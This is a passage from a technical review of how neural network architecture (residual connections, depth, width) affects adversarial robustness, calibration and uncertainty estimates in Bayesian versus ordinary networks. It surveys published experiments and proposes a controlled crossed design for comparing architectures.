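### Does architecture act alike in Bayesian and ordinary networks?

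Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, say that the effect of architecture is "identical" in Bayesian and ordinary networks. They give this as a reason to study the prior instead, and do not test the claim. If they are right, the large body of research on ordinary networks would answer most of the question about robustness.

Their own description of a Bayesian network gives a reason for doubt, because the posterior depends on the architecture. Changing the architecture therefore changes both the functions being averaged and the weight each one gets.

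The prior can change robust accuracy even when the architecture is fixed. Blaas and Roberts used mean-field inference on a network with hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units, and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.1. On MNIST, raising the prior variance of each weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 23.6% to 30.9%. Raising it to 10 reduced robust accuracy to 20.5%. Clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 95%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy at the same three variances was 6.2%, 8.3% and 8.8%.

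Bayesian networks with the same prior variance for each weight can differ in sensitivity before training if their widths differ. The researchers bound a network's sensitivity by multiplying the expected norms of its weight matrices. For a large random matrix, this norm is approximately the standard deviation of the weights times (√rows + √columns). Doubling all three hidden widths while keeping the variance of each weight the same would therefore multiply the bound under the prior by about 2.7.

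The results of Feng and colleagues allow a rough test of whether architecture has the same effect under every type of inference. The CNN's lead over ResNet-18 varied with the type of inference. On Fashion-MNIST under FGSM, the CNN led by 23.6 points for ordinary networks and 10.9 for MC dropout, but trailed by 2.9 for mean-field inference and 4.3 for function-space inference. Under PGD, it led by 3.4 points for ordinary networks and about 1 point for each Bayesian approximation.

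These figures neither support nor rule out an identical effect, because FGSM is unreliable, PGD leaves almost no room for differences to show, and the training settings varied with both architecture and inference method. The claim is still a reasonable first guess for robust accuracy, since Bayesian averaging itself gave little protection in the experiments.

The claim cannot hold in general for detection based on epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary network has zero mutual information whatever its architecture. In a Bayesian network, the architecture can change how much the posterior samples disagree, an effect that cannot occur in an ordinary network. Blaas and Roberts studied only changes in the predicted label, where comparing the two kinds of network is meaningful.

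### Defences designed for Bayesian networks

Because Bayesian averaging alone offers little protection, several researchers have combined it with adversarial training. Adv-BNN, a 2018 method by Xuanqing Liu and colleagues, trains a variational network on attacked images. Feng and colleagues describe later work in which its robustness fell substantially when the attack used expected gradients. They also cite a 2022 study in which Doan and colleagues observed that this kind of training may collapse the posterior onto a single peak. Networks sampled from such a posterior would show little disagreement that could be used to detect attacks.

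Replacing the training images with attacked ones also changes the data the posterior is conditioned on. Feng and colleagues argue that the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior, even if the training procedure looks like ordinary variational inference.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, address this by including the attacker in the model. They describe the attack as a probability distribution, p(x′ | x, w), over altered inputs x′ for a clean input x and network weights w. Their first defence works during training and replaces the usual probability of a label with

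p(y | x, w) = average of p(y | x′, w) over the possible attacks x′

Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and the true label has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The model averages these to 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51. Adversarial training would use only the worse attack, which gives a loss of 1.20. Arce and colleagues show that their method becomes standard adversarial training if the attack is always the worst one and the network has a single setting of the weights. They also report that training against a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

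Their second defence works at prediction time, treating the clean input as unknown and averaging the predictions for the inputs that could have produced the altered one. A simple version uses the training images as candidates and gives more weight to those that the attacker could more plausibly have turned into the observed image. Each prediction requires access to the whole training set and the probability of each possible alteration, which has no simple formula for many-step attacks such as PGD.

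These defences could make architectures easier to compare, because higher robust accuracies would avoid a floor effect. Random noise can follow the same distribution for every architecture, but gradient-based attacks produce different training images for each network. With these attacks, one network could therefore be more robust because of its architecture or because of the images it was trained on.

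## Surveys of many trained models

The studies that attacked Bayesian networks compared two architectures at a time, which is too few to show how common a difference is. Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of networks, almost none of them Bayesian. Some use public models, which are large and in real use, but different developers trained them in different ways, so training varies along with architecture. Others study every architecture that a small set of building blocks allows, all trained with one recipe. Using one recipe avoids much of this problem, but the networks and images in these surveys are small.

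### Public ImageNet classifiers

*What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measured calibration error and AUROC for 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries, using the probability of the predicted label as each network's confidence. AUROC here is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85.

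A group of vision transformers (ViTs) did best on both measures at every model size. One of them reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach even 95%, however many of its least confident predictions were excluded.

Architecture alone does not explain this lead, because other ViTs lacked it. Galil and colleagues compared seven training recipes, and only three produced outstanding ViTs. One of those three did not use pretraining, in which a network first learns from another dataset. In eight pairs of ViTs that differed only in pretraining, pretraining improved AUROC by just 0.0016. Differences in optimisers and image augmentation did not explain the results either. The only remaining candidate explanation was the number of images per training step, which was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most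 2,048 in the others. That difference may be too small to explain the gap.

The libraries also contain pairs of networks that have the same architecture and differ in only one training method. Among these pairs, distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's predictions, improved uncertainty estimates more than pretraining or adversarial training did. It often helped even when the imitated network's own estimates were much worse.

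Whether larger networks do better depends on the family. The table gives rank correlations of parameter count with calibration and with AUROC, where a positive number means that larger models tend to do better:

| Family | Models | Size and calibration | Size and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| XCiT, another transformer | 28 | 0.94 | −0.79 |
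| XCiT with distillation | 28 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| VGG | 8 | −0.90 | 0.71 |

Across all 523 models, size and calibration were almost unrelated. In ViTs, the sign of the correlation changed with the training recipe, so the effect of size depends on training as well as architecture. The VGG family comes closest to a test of depth, since its eight members are plain networks with 11 to 19 layers, half of them with batch normalisation. Larger VGGs tended to have worse calibration and a higher AUROC, but these trends are rank correlations, which ignore the size of the differences. All eight AUROC values lie between 0.862 and 0.868.

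*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. ViT and MLP-Mixer, which do not rely on convolutions, were among the best calibrated. MLP-Mixer is a fully connected vision model, so a model with fully connected layers can be well calibrated, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of their width.

Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The calibration trend reversed on heavily corrupted images, most clearly after temperature scaling. This method divides a network's outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out images, to correct general over- or underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues also compared pairs of models by estimating a total penalty for errors and refusals. The more accurate model had a lower penalty than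 the better calibrated one at refusal rates of up to 70%, so small differences in calibration may matter little in practice.

### Unfamiliar classes and MC dropout

In a companion study, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on images of classes they had not learned. An existing test of this kind, ImageNet-O, consists of images that ResNet-50 had failed to flag as unfamiliar. ResNet-50 scored worst of the 525 models on ImageNet-O, more because of how the images were chosen than because of its architecture.

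Galil and colleagues therefore built a separate test for each network. They measured the network's average confidence on every unfamiliar class, sorted the classes by that average, and picked eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from easiest to hardest. They then tested the network on other images from those classes. Each test includes the classes that are most difficult for that network, but the images differ between networks.

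The same group of ViTs did best. More accurate models also tended to detect unfamiliar classes better, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.73 at all but the two hardest levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. An architecture may therefore appear to detect unfamiliar classes well mainly because it classifies familiar ones well.

MC dropout was the only Bayesian approximation in either study. On familiar classes, it lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.023 in all eleven networks tested, which were the eight VGG networks and three MobileNets (small convolutional networks). On unfamiliar classes it generally helped, but the gains varied by family, with MobileNets improving more on easy classes and ViTs more on hard ones.

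Only part of this gain comes from dropout, because when the researchers switched dropout on, they also replaced the top probability with the entropy of the averaged prediction. Entropy from a single pass without dropout improved detection in most cases, and 30 passes with dropout usually added only a little. The choice of score can also change which architecture looks best. Using the raw outputs before softmax improved detection by 10.6% in the best ViT but made it worse in most models.

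### How pretraining can mislead

Suppose that two families contain ten models each, and that calibration error depends only on whether a model's developers pretrained it on a large dataset. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Pretrained on large data | Not pretrained | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 8 models, error 0.02 | 2 models, error 0.06 | 0.028 |
| Family B | 2 models, error 0.02 | 8 models, error 0.06 | 0.052 |

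Going by the family averages, family A looks almost twice as well calibrated, but the two architectures have exactly the same calibration error after the same training. Comparing them within either of the middle columns would reveal this.

Minderer and colleagues tested whether the amount of pretraining data affects calibration in BiT, a family of residual networks with versions pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the calibration errors were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a small BiT model, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration, so the amount of pretraining data does not explain why ViT was better calibrated than BiT. Model size does not fully explain it either.

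Minderer and colleagues infer from this that architecture is a major determinant of calibration. However, families also differ in their optimisers, augmentation and other training choices, and any of these can be mistaken for an effect of architecture, like pretraining in the invented example. The ViTs that lost their lead under other training recipes are a real example. The study ruled out two other explanations, which makes an effect of architecture more plausible but does not establish it.

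### Complete sets of small architectures

*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides two complete sets of small image classifiers. In the first, each network repeats a small module, called a cell, with six connections. Each connection can be a large or small convolution, average pooling, a shortcut or nothing, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Many of these compute the same thing, leaving 6,466 distinct cells. In the second set, every network uses the same cell, but the number of channels varies at five points in the network, with eight options at each, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 networks.

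*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) reports attacks on networks built from all 6,466 distinct cells and trained without adversarial examples. Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%. The average covers four attacks and many perturbation sizes, some as small as 0.1/255, so it partly reflects accuracy on clean images, which also varied.

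Automated searches through the set give a better idea of the spread at similar clean accuracy. These are averages over 100 runs of one search method, with a budget of 1/255:

| Search goal | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but accuracy under attack rose by 4 to 7 points. The two versions of PGD gave such different results partly because the ordinary one pushed each image towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. Causing that particular error is harder than causing any error, so the 41% and 48% figures overstate robustness.

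The 408 networks of equal size also offer some evidence on depth. Two convolutions in a cell can be stacked one after the other, which makes the network deeper, or placed side by side. They were stacked in most of the 20 most robust networks. A shortcut from the cell's input to its output did not seem to reduce robustness if stacked convolutions ran alongside it. Jung and colleagues present this as a first observation. One cannot tell how much stacking helps without knowing how common it is among the other 388 networks.

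A complete set of networks also includes, for each network, others that differ from it in only one connection. Jung and colleagues compared the cell with the highest clean accuracy to all cells that differ from it in one connection. Replacing a large convolution with average pooling made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Averaging the effect of one such change over all pairs of cells that differ only in that change would be much stronger evidence than its effect on a single cell.

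Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured calibration in both sets. They trained 39,234 architectures on three datasets each, which they count as 117,702 networks. Widening every layer from 8 to 64 channels, which also increased the number of weights roughly 64-fold, had only a modest effect on calibration error on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet16-120, a set of tiny photographs in 120 classes, it raised the error from 3% to 8%.

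On CIFAR-10, good networks with similar accuracy differed little in calibration. Two searches ended at 93.6% accuracy, with calibration errors of 3.9% and 4.2%. Tao and colleagues also ranked the cells by a score that combines accuracy and calibration, and all of the top 20 had a shortcut on the same connection. If they number the connections as Jung and colleagues do, this shortcut runs from the cell's input to its output, like a residual connection. The cells with this shortcut may have ranked highly because of better accuracy, better calibration or both.

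### Do rankings carry over between datasets?

Tao and colleagues ranked networks by calibration on each dataset and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. A correlation of zero means that the better calibrated of two networks on one dataset has an even chance of being better calibrated on another. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed little correlation, even though the datasets contain similar images, divided into 10 and 100 classes. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120, there was no correlation across all cells and a negative one among the 1,000 most accurate. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 were somewhat more correlated. Results were similar for eleven vision transformers.

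Temperature scaling also changed the rankings. On CIFAR-10, calibration error before scaling had almost no correlation with calibration error after it. By contrast, Galil and colleagues found that scaling left the order of their model families much the same, probably because those families differ widely, while the cells are so similar that small changes can reverse their order. The number of bins used to compute calibration error also affects such rankings.

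Jung and colleagues found that robustness rankings carried over between datasets only under FGSM. Under the other attacks, which take many steps, correlations between datasets were close to zero or negative. A floor effect at the larger perturbation budgets may partly explain this.

Tao and colleagues also compared calibration with robustness. Among the 1,000 most accurate cells on CIFAR-10, calibration error was strongly correlated with every measure of robustness. It was also correlated with clean accuracy, which could explain much of its correlation with robustness. When they included less accurate networks, most of these correlations disappeared, but calibration error was still correlated with accuracy under PGD attack.

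### Where surveys and experiments disagree

A survey can show how much networks differ, whether a pattern holds across many families, and which factors are worth testing in an experiment. But if the families were also trained differently, a survey cannot identify what caused a difference between them.

A shared training recipe does not fully solve this problem, because it may suit some architectures better than others. In *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, a supplement to their paper on robust networks, Peng and colleagues trained 21 standard architectures on ImageNet with the same fast form of adversarial training. ResNet-50 reached 30.4% robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255, while ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network modelled on transformers, reached 10.5%. SqueezeNet failed to learn, with an accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With recipes chosen for each network,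 ConvNeXt-T did better than ResNet-50, scoring 41.6% under AutoAttack against 35.5% for a ResNet-50 with a smoother activation function.

Surveys and experiments disagree about how much architecture affects robustness and how general the effect is. Accuracy varies by 19 points among Jung and colleagues' equally large networks, several times the typical gain of about 3 points from rearranging depth and width under adversarial training. However, their set includes many poor designs that nobody would choose, and their score covers very small perturbation budgets. Deeper and narrower networks did better on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the adversarial training experiments, whereas the survey's rankings under many-step attacks did not transfer. The experiments are the better guide here because adversarial training keeps accuracy under attack well above the floor.

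Calibration results conflict as well. A 2017 study by Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of a ResNet and found that larger versions were worse calibrated. Later surveys found no such general rule, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that researchers have not reached agreement. Both findings can be true because the effect of size depends on the model family, training recipe and dataset, so a sound result for one family may not hold for another.

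MC dropout helped most networks in the survey of unfamiliar classes, but in the experiments of Vadera and colleagues it made a Wide ResNet worse on both datasets. We can't conclude much about Bayesian networks in general from either result. Apart from the tests with MC dropout, the surveys measured only ordinary networks. We therefore can't use them to check the experiments in which epistemic uncertainty shrank as networks widened, or to determine whether an architecture that is well calibrated with one setting of the weights also has a good posterior.

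## Designing a controlled comparison: what to vary and what to hold fixed

Nearly all existing comparisons changed something else along with the architecture, such as the training recipe or the placement of dropout. A controlled experiment avoids this, but its designers must first decide what to estimate, because "the effect of residual connections" can mean three different things.

### Three effects to estimate

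The fixed-recipe effect is the change in a score when one feature of the architecture changes and everything else stays the same, including the learning rate and the number of training steps. The retuned effect is the change when each architecture gets the settings that suit it best. The interaction is the effect in a Bayesian network minus the effect in its ordinary counterpart. It would show, for example, whether Bayesian inference amplifies the advantage of a DenseNet over a VGG.

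These robust accuracies are invented:

| Invented example | Plain | Residual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same recipe for both | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Ordinary, each tuned separately | 46% | 51% | 5 points |
| Bayesian, each tuned separately | 48% | 58% | 10 points |

When both networks use the same training recipe, the effect of architecture is 10 points. Tuning the recipe for each network reduces the effect to 5 points, because the shared recipe suited the residual network better. The smaller figure matters more to someone choosing an architecture. The interaction between architecture and Bayesian averaging is also 5 points, since averaging adds 2 points to the plain network and 7 to the residual one.

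Only the interaction measures how much of architecture's effect is specific to Bayesian networks. Someone who tested only the Bayesian networks would find a 10-point gain and might attribute all of it to the posterior, although half of it occurs without averaging. Blaas and Roberts effectively assume that the interaction is zero when they call the effect of architecture identical in both kinds of network.

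The interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a shortcut raises accuracy from 50% to 60% in ordinary networks and from 80% to 88% in Bayesian ones. In percentage points, the interaction is 8 − 10 = −2. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the gains are 0.41 and 0.61, so the interaction is +0.20. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

The interaction doesn't help in assessing mutual information, because mutual information is always zero in an ordinary network. For that measure, it is useful to compare each approximation with a reference posterior instead.

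The ordinary network should share as much as possible with its Bayesian counterpart. For MC dropout, it can be the same trained weights with dropout off at prediction time. For sampling and variational inference, it is a network trained with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. A Gaussian prior with variance τ² corresponds to λ = 1/(2τ²), as *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* notes. If τ² is 0.2, then λ is 2.5 when the loss is summed over the training examples. If the software instead averages the loss over 40,000 examples, λ must be divided by 40,000, which gives about 0.00006.

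A deep ensemble is a useful second baseline, because averaging several networks often helps even when they represent the posterior poorly. If an ensemble shows the same interaction as a Bayesian network, averaging alone may explain it.

### Varying residual connections, depth and width

Take a small classifier of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Its first convolutional layer produces 8 channels. Two blocks follow, each with two convolutional layers that go from 8 channels to m and back to 8. Average pooling then shrinks each channel to 4 × 4 values, which gives 128 features. These go into a fully connected layer of h units and a final layer of ten. With 3 × 3 filters, the parameter counts are:

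first layer: 72 + 8 = 80

each block: (72m + m) + (72m + 8) = 145m + 8

fully connected part: (128h + h) + (10h + 10) = 139h + 10

| Network | Blocks | Channels m | Units h | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 2 | 8 | 32 | 6,874 |
| Deeper | 6 | 8 | 32 | 11,546 |
| Size control for depth | 2 | 24 | 32 | 11,514 |
| Wider fully connected layer | 2 | 8 | 128 | 20,218 |
| Size control for width | 2 | 54 | 32 | 20,214 |
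| Deeper and wider | 6 | 8 | 128 | 24,890 |

Every block has 8 input and 8 output channels, so shortcuts add no weights, and the plain and residual versions of each network in the table are exactly the same size.

Two comparisons can test depth. The first is between the starting network and the deeper one, which has the same width but 4,672 more parameters. The second is between the deeper network and its size control, which has almost the same number of parameters but is shallower, with wider blocks. If the deeper network beats the starting network but not the control, the extra parameters explain the gain just as well as the extra depth does.

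A deeper residual network can start training from the same function as a shallower one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, study the effect of inserting a residual block whose output is initially zero, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In a plain network, a block with zero output would erase the signal, so a comparison between plain and residual networks cannot use this method.

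Widening the fully connected layer from 32 to 128 units leaves the convolutional part at 2,416 parameters. To control for total size, a second network adds the same number of extra parameters to the convolutional blocks instead. If only the wider fully connected layer changes the uncertainty estimates, total size is not the cause. The two networks still differ in computation, because a convolution uses each weight at all 784 positions in the image. The control needs about 12.2 million multiplications per image, compared with 1.9 million for the network with the wider fully connected layer.

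### What to hold fixed or match

Some confounders have fairly simple remedies:

| Confounder | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout placement | Deeper networks may have more layers with dropout, and shortcuts can bypass it | Use dropout only in the fully connected part, then repeat the test with dropout in every block |
| Dropout rate | The rate sets the size of the uncertainty directly | Report results for one shared rate and for a rate tuned to each architecture |
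| Pretraining | Public weights come from different recipes and exist only for some architectures | Train every network from random weights on the same images |
| Training length | One architecture may stop learning long before another | Save copies during training and compare them at equal steps and at equal training loss |
| Tuning effort | The architecture that gets more trials tends to look better | Give each the same number of trials and choose settings by negative log-likelihood on held-out data |

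Training length is especially important when comparing networks with and without shortcut connections, because deep plain and residual networks fitted the data at very different speeds in experiments by Cazenavette and colleagues.

The prior needs more care, because the same distribution over weights implies different predictions in different architectures. When the fully connected layer widens from 32 to 128 units, the prior variance of its outgoing weights should fall to a quarter to keep the output variance constant. Shortcuts cause a similar but less obvious problem. If the learned part F of a block roughly preserves the variance of its input, adding the input back doubles the variance. Six blocks then multiply it by 64, whereas a plain stack leaves it unchanged, so predictions drawn from the residual network's prior are much more confident.

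One remedy for a network with n blocks is to divide the prior variance of each F's output by n. The total growth is then (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, or 2.25 for two blocks and 2.52 for six, and a small change to the final layer's prior can correct for the remaining growth. To check the match, one can draw random weights from each prior and compare the predicted probabilities. Small mismatches may barely affect accuracy, since Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC performed well over a wide range of prior variances. Robustness may be more sensitive, because it changed with the prior variance in Blaas and Roberts's experiments.

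Some standard training techniques interfere with the posterior. Batch normalisation makes the network's output for each image depend on the other images in its training batch, so the likelihood no longer treats them separately. Izmailov and colleagues therefore used a method that normalises each image on its own. They also left out data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, because it makes the likelihood random and acts as if the dataset were larger than it is.

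A related choice is the posterior's temperature T. Some researchers sharpen the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1, because earlier work found that Bayesian networks perform poorly without sharpening. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of that effect to data augmentation. They also found that a lower T made predictions more robust to noise in the images, so tuning T separately for each architecture could create a false difference in robustness. Setting T to 1 for every architecture avoids this.

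The ordinary networks must follow the same restrictions as the Bayesian ones, even if this lowers their accuracy. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary residual network reached only 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training only the ordinary network with data augmentation would confuse the effect of the inference method with the effect of the data.

### Why matching accuracy can mislead

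More accurate networks often have better uncertainty estimates, so it seems fair to compare only networks of equal accuracy. The trouble is that architecture itself affects accuracy. In this invented example, shortcuts raise accuracy by 4 points and have no effect on calibration, while a better training run improves both:

| Training run | Plain: accuracy | Plain: calibration error | Residual: accuracy | Residual: calibration error |
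|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 84% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Average | 86% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Good | 88% | 4% | 92% | 4% |

Averaged over all runs, the two architectures have the same calibration error. Comparing only networks with 88% accuracy makes the residual network look worse by 2 points, because it matches a poor residual run with a good plain one. Stopping the residual network early to equalise accuracy causes the same problem.

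Matching networks on accuracy can also remove part of the effect under study. If shortcut connections improve the negative log-likelihood by making the network more accurate, that improvement is a real effect of the architecture. The main result should therefore be the unadjusted difference between architectures. A plot of the uncertainty score against accuracy, with one point per trained network, can then suggest how much of that difference accuracy might explain.

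Ignoring accuracy altogether is no better, because a network that guesses at chance level can appear perfectly robust if robustness is measured by how often an attack changes the predicted label. When Blaas and Roberts set the prior variance to 0.01, their network classified only 10% of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance level, and PGD changed none of its predicted labels.

### Building a reference posterior

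When a Bayesian approximation scores differently on two architectures, the exact posteriors may differ, the approximation errors may differ, or both. Separating these causes requires a reference close to the exact posterior for every architecture, which is why the networks in the table are so small.

The comparison with the reference has to use predictions, not weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that when a ReLU network has more units than it needs, its weights can remain uncertain even with unlimited data. Suppose the true function is ReLU(x), which one unit can represent with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. In a network with two units, both weights of one unit can be √c and both weights of the other √(1 − c). The units then contribute c · ReLU(x) and (1 − c) · ReLU(x), which add up to ReLU(x). The squared weights sum to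 2 for any c between 0 and 1, so neither the data nor the prior's penalty on large weights can determine c. A wider network therefore has more weight uncertainty that doesn't affect its predictions.

The usual convergence check starts several independent sampling runs, called chains, and computes for each quantity of interest

R̂ ≈ √(1 + B/W)

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' averages. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. Applied to the weights of a neural network, the check often fails. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023), a tutorial, traces this mainly to the posterior's many peaks. With 32 interchangeable hidden units, every solution has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ reorderings that make identical predictions, and two chains will almost never settle on the same one.

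The check is more informative when applied to predictions, but its result depends on the threshold. Suppose the probability of the true label has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of two chains. Under the older threshold of 1.1, the chains pass if their averages differ by up to 0.065, while under 1.01 they pass only if the difference is at most 0.02. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) cites an argument that 1.1 is too lax to estimate even an average reliably. The stricter threshold is realistic for small networks, which mostly met it for the likelihood and similar quantities in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021).

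The chains may not need to agree with each other. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a well-calibrated network whose chains made substantially different predictions, and argues that a good check should not penalise this, because the average needs samples from different peaks of the posterior. The experiment does need an average that another set of chains would reproduce. To test this, one can split the chains into two groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure how much the two averages differ. No check can rule out that every chain misses the same region of the posterior, in which case even a reproducible average could be wrong.

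### When the sampler depends on the architecture

A sampler may work better on some architectures than on others, and this can look like an effect of architecture on the posterior. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* found that chains in small networks stayed at separate peaks, and that sampled predictions varied more as width increased. One possible reason is that a chain gets stuck when all ReLU units are off, because the gradient is then zero. In a network with one positive input, one hidden layer of M units and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, all units are off with probability 2⁻ᴹ, which is 1 in 16 for 4 units and about 1 in a million for 20. An apparent rise in epistemic uncertainty with width could therefore be due to the sampler exploring wide networks better.

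In the same experiments, the score of the averaged prediction levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. Plotting the score against the number of chains for each architecture would show whether it has levelled off there too. Giving every architecture equal computing time is a poor substitute for this check, because the deep networks would have a worse reference. When Sheinkman and Wade went from one hidden layer to six, HMC took more than 15 times as long with ReLU activations and more than 30 times as long with sigmoid.

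The sampler's settings also depend on the architecture. Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each HMC path to πα/2, where α is the prior standard deviation of the weights. With α² = 0.2 and a step size of 0.00001, each path takes 70,248 steps. If the prior variance differs between layers, no single path length suits them all. Writing each weight as its prior standard deviation times a standardised variable, and sampling the standardised variables, solves this because they have the same prior scale in every layer of every network. The step size still needs tuning for each architecture. On the residual network, raising it from 0.00001 to 0.0005 cut the share of accepted proposals from 72% to 12.5%.

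### Measuring the distance from the reference

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of how closely a method matches HMC. Agreement is the share of test images to which both give the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over images. For example, the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) have a total variation of 0.2. These are some of their results for a residual network of depth 20 on CIFAR-10:

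| Method compared with HMC | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical learning rate | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% |
| Mean-field inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% |
| Ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% |

The first row compares one HMC chain with the average of two others, so it shows how much the reference varies between chains. A method with a total variation of 0.08 would be about as close to HMC as the HMC chains are to each other. Stochastic gradient HMC had the same accuracy as HMC, but its total variation was clearly above 0.08, so accuracy alone doesn't show how closely a method matches HMC.

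These results all come from one residual architecture and leave out MC dropout. Repeating the measurements on plain and residual versions of several small networks would show directly whether the approximation error depends on the architecture. Both measures use only the averaged prediction, so the comparison should also include the mutual information for each image.

### What samplers can handle

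HMC still requires a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 reference used three chains of 290 samples each, and each sample took 70,248 passes through the training data, for a total of about 61 million passes. The digit classifiers above have at most 24,890 parameters, well below the few hundred thousand that Feng and colleagues regard as the practical limit.

Newer samplers need less computation. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) uses a relative of HMC in which the simulated particle's total energy stays constant. Each chain starts from a member of a deep ensemble. The method ran faster and gave better samples than a self-tuning version of HMC, but it still needs the whole training set at every step, which limits it to fairly small datasets.

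Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, removed that requirement by computing each step from a small batch of data. Batches make the gradient noisy, and the noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples. Rescaling the gradient to even out the noise removes much of this bias. They tested the method on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, allowing each sampler the same number of passes through the data. The scores are average log-probability densities of the true values, so higher is better:

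| Sampler | Airfoil noise | Bike sharing | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set at each step | 0.665 | 0.226 | 2.204 |
| Small batches, rescaled gradient | 0.633 | 0.221 | 2.018 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 0.177 | 0.145 | 1.063 |

The rescaled sampler nearly matched the full-data one on two datasets and fell somewhat short on the third. It did very well on LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,000 parameters, but on ResNet-7, which has 428,000, it diverged at every step size the researchers tried. Sampling became stable when Sommer and colleagues added automatic step-size tuning and a rule that rejects steps with unusually large numerical errors. Someone who saw only the scores from before these changes might have blamed the architecture for the sampler's failure.

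With these additions, the method worked on ResNet-18 and on a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Sommer and Rügamer also list a convolutional network with 73 million parameters and a language model in which the sampler covered 218 million of the 8 billion parameters. Making a prediction with the samples can also take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network.

Samplers that use small batches are good enough to extend the comparison to standard image networks, but they remain somewhat biased, and nobody can confirm that they converge on networks that large. Before relying on such a sampler, a tester should compare it with a full-data sampler on small plain and residual networks to see whether its error depends on the architecture.

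### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every combination of the factors. With two levels each, the digit classifier gives eight architectures:

| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Absent | Present |
| Depth | 2 blocks | 6 blocks |
| Fully connected width | 32 units | 128 units |

The design then pairs each architecture with five methods, which makes 40 combinations: an ordinary network, a deep ensemble, MC dropout, mean-field inference and a full-data sampler. The two size controls, each with and without shortcuts, add four architectures. Running the design once with a shared recipe and once with separate tuning measures both the fixed-recipe and the retuned effect.

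It may seem simpler to start from one network and change one factor at a time, but that can miss the best combination. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

| Invented example | 2 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 50% |
| Residual | 60% | 68% |

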